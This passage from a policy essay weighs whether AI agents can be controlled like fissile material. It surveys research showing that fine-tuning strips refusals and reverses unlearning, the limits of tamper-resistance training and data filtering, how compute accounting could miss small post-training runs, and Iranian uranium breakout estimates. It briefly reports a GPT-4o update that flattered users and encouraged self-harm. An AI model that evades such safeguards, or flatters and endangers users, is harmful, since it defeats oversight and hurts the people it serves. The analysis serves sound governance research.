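Refusals don't seem to have become much harder to remove since. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against tampering, and found at least one serious weakness in all 21. After the most effective attack, each model scored above 0.74 for harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and lost no more than a tenth of its score for general knowledge.

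Those models had at most 8 billion weights, and the leading open-weight models are far larger. Few tests of the large ones have been published. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

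A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on harmless company documents. It may not notice unless it tests for this.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. That is a fair point in favour of refusals, but it matters less once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, because everyone else can simply download it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

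A model that refused to act as an agent would also have trouble telling an automatic loop from a person. If a programmer asks a chatbot for the next command, runs it and pastes the result back into the chat, the model receives much the same text as it would from a loop. To refuse the loop reliably, it would have to refuse the programmer too, which would make it a poor tool.

### Unlearning

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found that unlearning mostly doesn't erase knowledge from a model. Retraining on some of the supposedly erased facts restored 88 per cent of the original accuracy on other facts, which could not be guessed from the first set. If unlearning had erased those other facts, the model would have had to learn each one again, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

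*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports successful attacks on every unlearning method it tested. Developers of such defences often say their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

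### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known attempt to make such restrictions last is the method in Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They call it TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training program then repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how far it succeeded, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In slightly simplified form, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

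λ<sub>TR</sub> · E[L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ))] + λ<sub>retain</sub> · L<sub>retain</sub>(θ)

The first term is the average success of the simulated attacks. The second measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities, and is included because a developer could otherwise stop any attack by filling the weights with noise. The two λs set the relative importance of the terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on three hazardous subjects, where random guessing would score 25. LLMU was the most durable of the earlier unlearning methods in the comparison.

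| Subject | No defence | LLMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General accuracy lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 7.5 points |

On these figures, TAR resisted attacks far better than LLMU, but its loss of general accuracy is a serious disadvantage for a developer with competitors. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at keeping knowledge restricted. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get a harmful answer from a TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

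Even the better results proved fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise, using the inventors' published models. They found that repeating nearly the same tests with different random seeds could be enough to make both defences fail. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims hundreds.

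Qi and colleagues conclude that inventors of such defences should say exactly which attacks the defences withstand, not that the defences are worthless. The label "tamper-resistant" means very little without a stated attacker, method and amount of training. Qi and colleagues give the example of burglar-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools. The IAEA also states the assumptions behind its conversion times.

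### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering training data has had the best results so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Their filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, and the rest go straight into the training data. The stricter version, which takes less compute, discards every flagged document. This removed 8.42 per cent of the main training set. In the more careful version, a small language model reads the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones. This took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

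The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on a form of the biology test that doesn't show the model all the possible answers at once. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which costs roughly $100 at the rental prices used earlier. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. The biology texts in their attack came from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and really dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

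They are also frank about the limits of the method:

- The models were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and had no training as chatbots.
- The tests were multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, which stand in for dangerous knowledge without measuring it directly.
- A better attack than theirs might succeed sooner.
- A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt. A second defence reduced this problem, but no combination they tried survived fine-tuning and supplied text together.

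Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter. Removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a niche topic. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate closely linked abilities, such as attacking and defending a computer network.

### Whether a developer could filter out agency

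A developer might hope to make a lasting tool in the same way, by removing whatever teaches a model to pursue goals. *Deep Ignorance* did not test this. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models single questions, which a model can answer without acting as an agent.

They suspect, however, that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents. They don't expect it to work for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model can show these without precise knowledge. Two other groups had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

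Agency looks more like a propensity in this respect. Ordinary text is full of people who want something, try to get it, fail and try another way. This pattern runs through detective novels, military histories, repair manuals and the forums where programmers fix each other's bugs. The strict biology filter had to discard one document in twelve to remove a single part of one science. A filter for goal-directed behaviour would have to discard much of the training text, and a model trained on the rest might struggle with tasks as simple as explaining a recipe.

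But agency is a capability as well as a propensity. Long tasks require a reliability that models seem to acquire largely through practice. A developer can withhold that practice by filtering records of AI agents at work out of the training data and skipping reinforcement learning on agent tasks. This would produce a strong chat model that is, according to the conversion table, one to six months away from being an agent.

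That distance is real, but it would be hard to preserve. An attacker's bottleneck in biology is likely to be training material, whereas material for training agency is easy to get. Xiao and colleagues needed only four students and an existing agent to produce their 78 demonstrations, and the same method could produce thousands more without a virologist or secret information.

Vulnerability to supplied text is also a bigger problem when the restriction is on agency. If a model can answer a question about viruses only when given the relevant paper, it adds little for a person who could read the paper. But a model that can follow written instructions for using a command line does the work itself, and a scaffold can include those instructions in every prompt.

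Aguirre's suggestion of training models to be poor at planning would probably work no better. If a model had already learned to plan from its pretraining data, the training would be a form of unlearning, which fine-tuning has repeatedly reversed.

### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluations found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI has no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing an existing copy. People download that model more than 3 million times a month from the website Hugging Face alone.

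Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a company cannot make a published model private again. The company also can't see who is using the copies or for what, and a correction helps only the users who choose to install it. The social enterprise Concordia AI wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), which publishes the GLM models. The framework also lists the benefits of open weights at length, including independent research, and most of the tampering experiments described above depended on open weights.

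Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a small company would count as well resourced. It could afford to rent the chips to fine-tune a model the size of GLM-4.5.

Companies that host private models often let customers fine-tune them, and the ten-example attack worked there too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore argues that restricting open weights is misdirected. But the altered copy of a hosted model stays on the company's servers, and the company can inspect the training examples, close the customer's account and delete the copy. Hossain and colleagues warn that customers can disguise harmful training data to get past such checks, so the company may be slow to notice, but it can still act once it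 does.

Releasing a model's weights affects the test for timely detection, D + R < C. For a hosted model, the response time R could be as short as the time it takes to switch off an account. Once the weights are public, a government can still prosecute people or seize computers, but nobody can withdraw the model, so early detection is much less useful.

In a staged release, a small group tries the model before its weights become public. This gives the developer time to find mistakes while it can still correct them, but it doesn't make publishing the weights any easier to reverse. Casper and colleagues also discuss running part of a model on the user's machine while the developer keeps the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and constant communication between the two parts slows the model down.

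### How far open models lag behind

Even if every leading company kept its best model on its own servers, comparable open-weight models would probably follow soon. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. The gap in scores is 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

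The lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model. On a test of reasoning about photographs of flat-pack furniture, the lag was about seven months.

These figures describe what developers have chosen to publish, and a law or a change of business plan could lengthen the lag. They also measure general capability, not agency. But if the pattern continues, a restriction that depends on keeping a model on a company's servers will hold for only four to seven months before anyone can download a model about as capable. The downloaded model may not need converting into an agent, since GLM-4.5 was already one when its developer published the weights.

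## The limiting step: fissile material and its possible AI counterparts

Anyone who downloads a strong open-weight model skips the most expensive stage of AI development, because the original developer has already paid for it. A government that wants a nuclear bomb has no comparable shortcut, because its most expensive stage is producing highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which can't be downloaded.

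### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent just under $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks the total down by site:

| Site or item | Main purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | Producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
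| Special operating materials | Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bomb | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A back-up for the plutonium reactors | $27 million | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, 21 times as much as Los Alamos. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes that the project was arguably more about industrial production than scientific research. He argues that Germany never got close to a bomb because it never moved from laboratory work to an industrial programme, even though its scientists were not very far behind in their understanding.

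These shares are probably higher than a later country would have to spend on material. The Americans did not know which method would work best, so they paid for three kinds of enrichment plant as well as plutonium production. A country that chose one proven method could avoid much of that duplication.

The most expensive step need not be the slowest, but in 1945 the supply of uranium determined when the Hiroshima bomb could be used. By Cochran's chronology, the United States dropped the bomb at most 23 days after Oak Ridge had produced enough uranium for it.

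### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began to test how much of the remaining work depended on secrets. According to the Nuclear Museum, it wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no nuclear weapons experience could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that an unknown "Nth" country would be next to get the bomb.

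The laboratory gave the job to three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a credible design, which nobody built. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, reports that the laboratory later told the physicists that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

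The result doesn't mean that any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory was selective, and all three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could use its computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos had not known. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, thought much of the skill was hard to pass on in writing.

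The experimenters' file also includes an estimate that the reactor and processing plants their imaginary country needed to make plutonium would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and needed several hundred staff. The report calls this the "major expense" of the weapon. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on Wellerstein's blog, points out that a paper design is a very small step compared with producing the material and building the device. Secrecy about the design might delay a determined government by a few years, but could not stop one that already had plutonium.

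### What makes fissile material a good control point

A control point is something that governments can limit or watch in order to prevent something else. Fissile material works well as one for six reasons:

1. It is necessary. Every nuclear bomb needs it, so a government that cannot get any has no other way to build one.
2. It is scarce. Nature supplies no highly enriched uranium and practically no plutonium, so somebody has to make the bomb material.
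3. It is slow to make. On average, countries took a decade or more to produce a significant quantity.
4. Inspectors can detect it physically. It gives off radiation, and centrifuges scatter distinctive uranium particles that inspectors can find some distance away.
5. Inspectors can count it. A state declares so many kilograms, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they measure.
6. It is close to the weapon. Few steps remain once a state has it, and few civilian activities need it in weapon-grade form.

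Physical detection can distinguish two objects that look the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

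Necessity is the most important of the six properties. If a bomb could work with some other material, a government could use that instead, however well inspectors counted plutonium.

Because weapon-grade metal is so close to the weapon, strict limits on it inconvenience very few people, but a state that already has the metal may be only days from finished components. Governments therefore also restrict the plants that make the material, because making it is an earlier and slower stage. Accounting for the material is also imperfect, since a large reprocessing plant could lose many bombs' worth of plutonium without the loss exceeding its measurement error. Still, no other ingredient of a bomb has all six properties to nearly the same degree.

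### The candidates in AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates the inputs to AI on how easily a regulator could detect them, deny access to them and measure them, and on how few suppliers there are. Computing hardware scores "high" on all four, while data, algorithms and skilled people score "high" on none. Trained models score "high" only on the number of suppliers, because few organisations can produce the leading ones.

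The table below instead applies the six tests, with a capable, general-purpose agent as the forbidden technology. The scores are rough judgements that draw on those ratings and on the conversion costs above.

| Candidate | Necessary? | Scarce? | Slow to make? | Physically detectable? | Countable? | Close to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material (for a bomb) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some error | Yes |
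| Advanced chips | Many to train a leading model, few to run one | Yes | Yes | In large clusters | Yes | No |
| Large training runs | Yes, but one run can supply everyone | Yes | Weeks or months | While they last | Yes, if the records are honest | Only if they include training to act |
| Trained weights | Yes | Only until somebody releases or steals them | The first copy is; later copies are not | No | No | Yes, for a strong general model |
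| Data and training environments for agents | Only if the model has not yet learned to act | Not very | Weeks or months | No | Poorly | Yes |
| Skilled staff | To train a model, but hardly to add a loop | Somewhat | Yes | Partly | Poorly | No |

Trained weights are the closest match to fissile material in function. Nobody can run an agent without them, and someone who has good ones needs little else to run one. But a rule based on counting them would fail as soon as one copy leaked.

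The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment used information to produce a design, but they would still have needed plutonium to build a weapon. Sastry and colleagues point out that published weights let a person with moderate expertise bypass the huge amount of computing needed for training. In AI, a leak of information can therefore provide the counterparts of both the design and the material.

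Training runs are better candidates because they use a lot of hardware for weeks or months, but they are easiest to notice while they are happening. A closed enrichment plant may still contain telltale particles of uranium, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no obvious equivalent for AI. An inspector who arrived a month after a run ended would have to rely on records and whatever the chips had logged.

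Of everything in the table, data and training environments come closest to separating agents from tools, because developers collect them to teach a model to act. But they are easy to hide and, as the 78 demonstrations for GLM-4.5 showed, fairly easy to make.

Skilled staff are also a poor target because, as Sastry and colleagues note, a free society can do little to restrict what people know or whom they work with. Even an effective restriction would not affect people who download a finished loop and a finished model.

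### The case for chips

The remaining candidate is chips, which many proposals already treat as the counterpart of fissile material. The physical case for this comparison is strong. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, of the kind developers used for leading models in 2024, would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking. Such a cluster needs a large building and a high-capacity electricity connection. Its owner can cut off a customer at any time, and two customers cannot use the same computing capacity at once, although they can easily use copies of the same file.

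One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the nuclear trade, where between 6 and 59 manufacturers supply each type of dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. This may make chips easier to control than nuclear equipment, but they are harder to stop at a border because they are not radioactive.

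Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds the inspection record encouraging, with no known major failure in the strongest of the widely used nuclear inspection systems. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most seriously when IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker suggests that governments start with a limited system for AI chips and give it the legal powers to expand later, as the nuclear systems did. By his rough estimate, direct inspection would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres.

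Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what inspectors would actually do. They would have to check that declared uses of chips were what the operator claimed, and that nobody was using chips secretly. The working paper offers six largely independent ways to get evidence:

- security features built into the chips, which could log what the chips do
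- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers have solved a long list of problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes a similar view of the technology and adds that physical access to data centres could often substitute for methods that are not ready. It proposes tracking chips rather than buildings, because several data centres can share one training run. Inspectors might then have to watch sites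 with as few as 5,000 chips.

Both works describe a procedure called compute accounting, which uses several of these methods. The operator declares every job its chips have run. Inspectors estimate the total computing done from power use or other measurements, rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, and check that the declared jobs add up to the total. The operator passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

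This is very like the accounting at a reprocessing plant, and it has the same weakness. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, so if inspectors can account for all but 1 per cent, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is far too little to train a leading model from scratch. But DeepSeek needed only 147,000 chip-hours to turn its base model into a reasoning model, so the unexplained hours would be enough to do that nearly five times. Compute accounting is therefore much better at detecting pretraining than what a developer does afterwards.

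### What chips do not reveal

An agent and a chatbot can come from the same pretraining run on the same chips. A regulator can therefore limit how capable both are by limiting chips, but cannot tell from the number of chips or FLOP which one a developer is making.

Inspectors can infer more about purpose from highly enriched uranium than from training compute. Few civilian activities need uranium enriched to 90 per cent, so finding it gives inspectors a good reason to ask questions. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable model has a much wider range of possible uses. An inspector who learns only that a company used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can't tell whether it trained a medical adviser, an autonomous hacker or a model that could serve as either.

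The same difficulty arises when the model runs. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips, so that a group can generate text but cannot take part efficiently in a large training run. This could help stop secret training, but it would not stop agents, because a language-model agent also works by generating text. Sastry and colleagues mention a similar problem with autonomous weapons. If a weapon that chooses its own targets looks and behaves like one under human control, an outside observer has no obvious way to verify the difference. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI has nothing like the neutron measurements that distinguished the two Soviet missiles.

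Most of the chip proposals aim to govern powerful AI in general, and few claim to separate tools from agents, so none of this means they fail by their own standards. Baker and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any technical limit that inspectors can verify will address the danger that prompted it.

Chips could still help a tool-only regime by giving inspectors a place to look for evidence in data and code. Much of the verification in the working paper aims to establish which models, data and code a data centre has used, so that inspectors can test them. If those methods worked, inspectors might learn that a company had trained its model on thousands of tasks with a command line, which would be good evidence that it was building an agent. Such inspections would be much more demanding than counting hardware, and they would miss anyone who added a loop to a finished model on a few chips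 elsewhere.

It helps to compare a chip with a centrifuge instead of with uranium, as Sastry and colleagues themselves suggest, because a chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. On that reading, training corresponds to enrichment, and the trained weights to enriched uranium. Export controls on chips then resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group's limits on enrichment plants. But nuclear safeguards also account for the enriched uranium after it leaves the plant, which nobody can do for published weights.

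### Which side of the hardest step the permitted technology is on

A country with power reactors and imported fuel still faces the hardest step, because it must build a reprocessing or enrichment plant before it can make bomb material.

A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot has already completed the hardest step in building an agent, which is developing the model. If a leading model costs $200 million to develop from scratch, training it to act as an agent would add only 5 per cent, even at $10 million, the top of the estimate. If the developer has already trained the model to use tools over many steps, as the leading companies now do, a user may only need to download a program that calls the model in a loop.

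A nuclear treaty with the same structure would let every country produce fissile material, as the United States did at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and forbid only the weapon design done at Los Alamos. The permitted work accounted for 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Inspectors would have to catch the design work, which accounted for 4 per cent, so no government would expect much warning before another country built a bomb.

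To intervene before the hardest step, a regulator would have to limit the pretraining of strong general models, including those that developers intend only as tools. Aguirre's cap on training compute does this. It works like a limit on enrichment and has a similar drawback, since it also forbids some things that people might want for peaceful reasons.

### Enrichment for fuel and training for action

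The contrast is weaker for countries that enrich their own uranium. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes well over half of the work needed to reach weapon grade, though reactor-grade uranium is useless in a bomb without further enrichment. The Netherlands, which has commercial enrichment plants, is therefore rather like a company with a strong chatbot. Both have legally done much of the hardest work and have relatively little left to do.

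Some countries can already produce fissile material, the hardest step towards a weapon. The nuclear system can tolerate this because there are few such countries, inspectors visit their plants, and the uranium stays where inspectors can measure it. A similar approach to AI would let only a few supervised organisations hold the weights of strong general models, even if they offered those models to the public as tools. This would require security strong enough to keep the weights inside a data centre and close monitoring of that data centre, both of which Scher and Thiergart describe. Those organisations would also have to stop publishing their weights.

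The contrast is also weaker on the AI side if a strong chat model that has never been trained to act needs a great deal of reinforcement learning to become an agent. According to xAI, Grok 4's reinforcement learning reached the scale of its pretraining, so about half of the computing may have come after the base model was finished. Reinforcement learning on that scale needs a large cluster, and it would be a much better control point for agents than pretraining, provided inspectors could tell what the model was being trained to do. They would need to know this because reinforcement learning can also improve a tool that only answers mathematical questions.

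Small versions of the stage would be much harder to notice. DeepSeek's two main training runs for its reasoning model used 512 chips for a total of less than 12 days, whereas Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second continuously, the 147,000 chip-hours would come to about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly a twentieth of Aguirre's proposed registration threshold. Under his rules, that figure would be added to the base model's total, but only if the developer reported it. Monitoring large clusters might therefore catch a company trying to build the best agent on the market but miss one willing to settle for a passable agent.

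## Breakout time for nuclear material and for AI

Even a company that would settle for a passable agent needs time to train one, and others might stop it before it finishes. The same is true of a government that already runs an enrichment plant and decides to make bomb material. Its breakout time is the time from that decision until it has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. American politicians largely judged the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by this number.

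### Where the nuclear clock stops

Breakout time ends well before a state has a bomb. For uranium, it usually ends when the state has enough uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, for one weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. The state must then turn the gas into metal components, which the IAEA expects to take one to three weeks, and build a weapon around them.

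Analysts also disagree about how much uranium one bomb requires. Most use the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235, which is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) assume 20 kg at that enrichment. This assumption alone shortens a breakout estimate by 28 per cent.

### Separative work

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238, and most of the removal comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Suppose a plant never loses any of the 7. It has to remove 825 uranium-238 atoms to reach 4 per cent, another 140 to reach 20 per cent, 23 more to reach 60 per cent, and about 4 more to reach 90 per cent.

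Real enrichment leaves some uranium-235 in the waste, and physicists measure the work it takes in separative work units (SWU). The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that the work needed for each kilogram of enriched uranium depends only on the concentration of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. A better centrifuge does the work faster but cannot reduce the amount of work needed.

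The first three rows below show results that the Washington Institute, an American think tank, reports from a calculator by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb test. They assume a final enrichment of 90 per cent. The last row is Holdren's and assumes 93 per cent.

| Starting uranium | Work left for each kilogram of bomb-grade uranium | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
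| Natural (0.7%) | 170.4 SWU | None |
| 3.67% | 63.3 SWU | 63% |
| 19.75% | 17.7 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 5.3 SWU | 97% |

For uranium enriched to 60 per cent, Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts the share of enrichment work already done at 99 per cent. His calculation stops at 90 per cent enrichment and seems to assume that more uranium-235 is left in the waste, which reduces the work required.

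Analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the amount a plant can do in a year. The Washington Institute calculates that a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year could turn uranium at 19.75 per cent into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about a month. By the same calculation, the plant would need three and a half months starting from 3.67 per cent and nine and a half months starting from natural uranium. These are minimum times because machines break down.

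A state can cut its breakout time by a factor of nine without building new centrifuges, just by stockpiling uranium at a higher enrichment level. Limiting the stockpile therefore matters as much as limiting the enrichment plant.

### Iran's breakout time from 2013 to 2022

In 2013 Iran had nearly enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to make one bomb after further enrichment. Its breakout time was two to three months. Under an interim deal that year, it stopped enriching to 20 per cent and diluted or converted what it had. The full agreement in 2015 capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stock at 300 kg of gas, and limited the number of working centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated the resulting breakout time at about 12 months.

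Estimates of Iran's breakout time under the nuclear deal differed, but much of the apparent disagreement was about what the deal would contain. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimated seven to nine months under the terms reported shortly before the deal. Those terms allowed about 6,500 centrifuges, whereas the final agreement allowed 5,060 to enrich uranium. On Heinonen's assumptions, 5,060 centrifuges would take about a year to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, and somewhat less if Iran also used its permitted stock.

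The United States withdrew in 2018, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. By June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran started enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. In June 2022, *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) reported that the breakout time had fallen to zero. Iran then had 43.1 kg of uranium at 60 per cent, just above the 41.7 kg that contains one significant quantity of uranium-235.

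Albright and Burkhard arrived at a breakout time of zero partly by changing the end point. Iran had no uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and they estimated that it would need a few weeks to make enough for a bomb, which is the breakout time on the usual definition.

There is a good case for setting the end point below 90 per cent enrichment, though, because that figure is a convention based on what weapon designers would prefer. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, points out that the IAEA treats all uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as direct-use material, and calls the common claim that a bomb needs 90 per cent "simply wrong". Holdren agrees that 60 per cent is enough for a powerful explosive, although the weapon would be heavier or give a smaller explosion.

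### The stock that inspectors cannot find

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites since the first attacks. On 13 November 2026 the agency sent its member states a restricted report on what it still knew.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is more than ten significant quantities. The 440.9 kg is an estimate of Iran's stock just before the June 2025 attacks, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check it since. The agency has also lost track of about 8,600 kg of uranium at lower enrichments. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station twice in the three months before the report, but Russia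 supplies that reactor's fuel and takes it back after use, so the visits reveal little about Iran's own enrichment.

The IAEA also still doesn't know exactly where a new Iranian enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. The bombing started that day, and the inspection never took place.

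The report's main conclusion is that the IAEA cannot rule out a diversion. The IAEA's board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Iran denies that it wants a bomb and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack.

Nobody can calculate a useful breakout time for Iran, because it is uncertain how much uranium and how many centrifuges the country would start with. Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons potential, estimates that if Iran can recover most of the uranium and some centrifuges, it could theoretically finish the enrichment in less than a month once it had set up new sites. If it can recover little or nothing, it could need several years. Before June 2025, inspectors reduced this uncertainty by visiting Iranian plants almost daily.

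### What breakout time leaves out

Even when the stock is known, the breakout estimate omits the time needed to build a weapon. Holdren cites respectable estimates of a month to a year for that stage. In 2022 Albright and Burkhard thought Iran could test a device or deploy a crude weapon within six months, but would need a year or two to put warheads on missiles.

A single bomb may also be the wrong threshold, because a government that reveals its programme with one untested weapon invites an attack and has little to deter it with. Thielmann (2014) therefore proposed measuring "effective breakout", the time a state needs to build a credible arsenal. In 2022, Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran needed no time to produce enough material for a first bomb but six months to produce enough for a fifth. By May 2025 the gap had almost closed, because Iran had so much uranium enriched to 60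 per cent that Lincy and Milhollin estimated it could produce enough material for all five in about a week.

Breakout estimates usually assume that the state uses plants that inspectors know about. American intelligence agencies thought Iran more likely to use secret ones, a route that specialists call sneak-out. Better centrifuges make sneak-out easier, because the same work fits into a smaller building. Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has ever rushed to build a bomb with material diverted from inspected plants, probably because it would risk discovery and an attack on the plants. Breakout estimates may still be useful, because a long breakout time could be one reason that nobody has tried.

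Breakout time also does not measure intent. Iran's breakout time fell by at least half between 2019 and 2020, yet the US State Department judged in 2020 that Iran was not working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran was shortening the time openly and in careful steps to win relief from sanctions. A government can seek a short breakout time as a bargaining tool.

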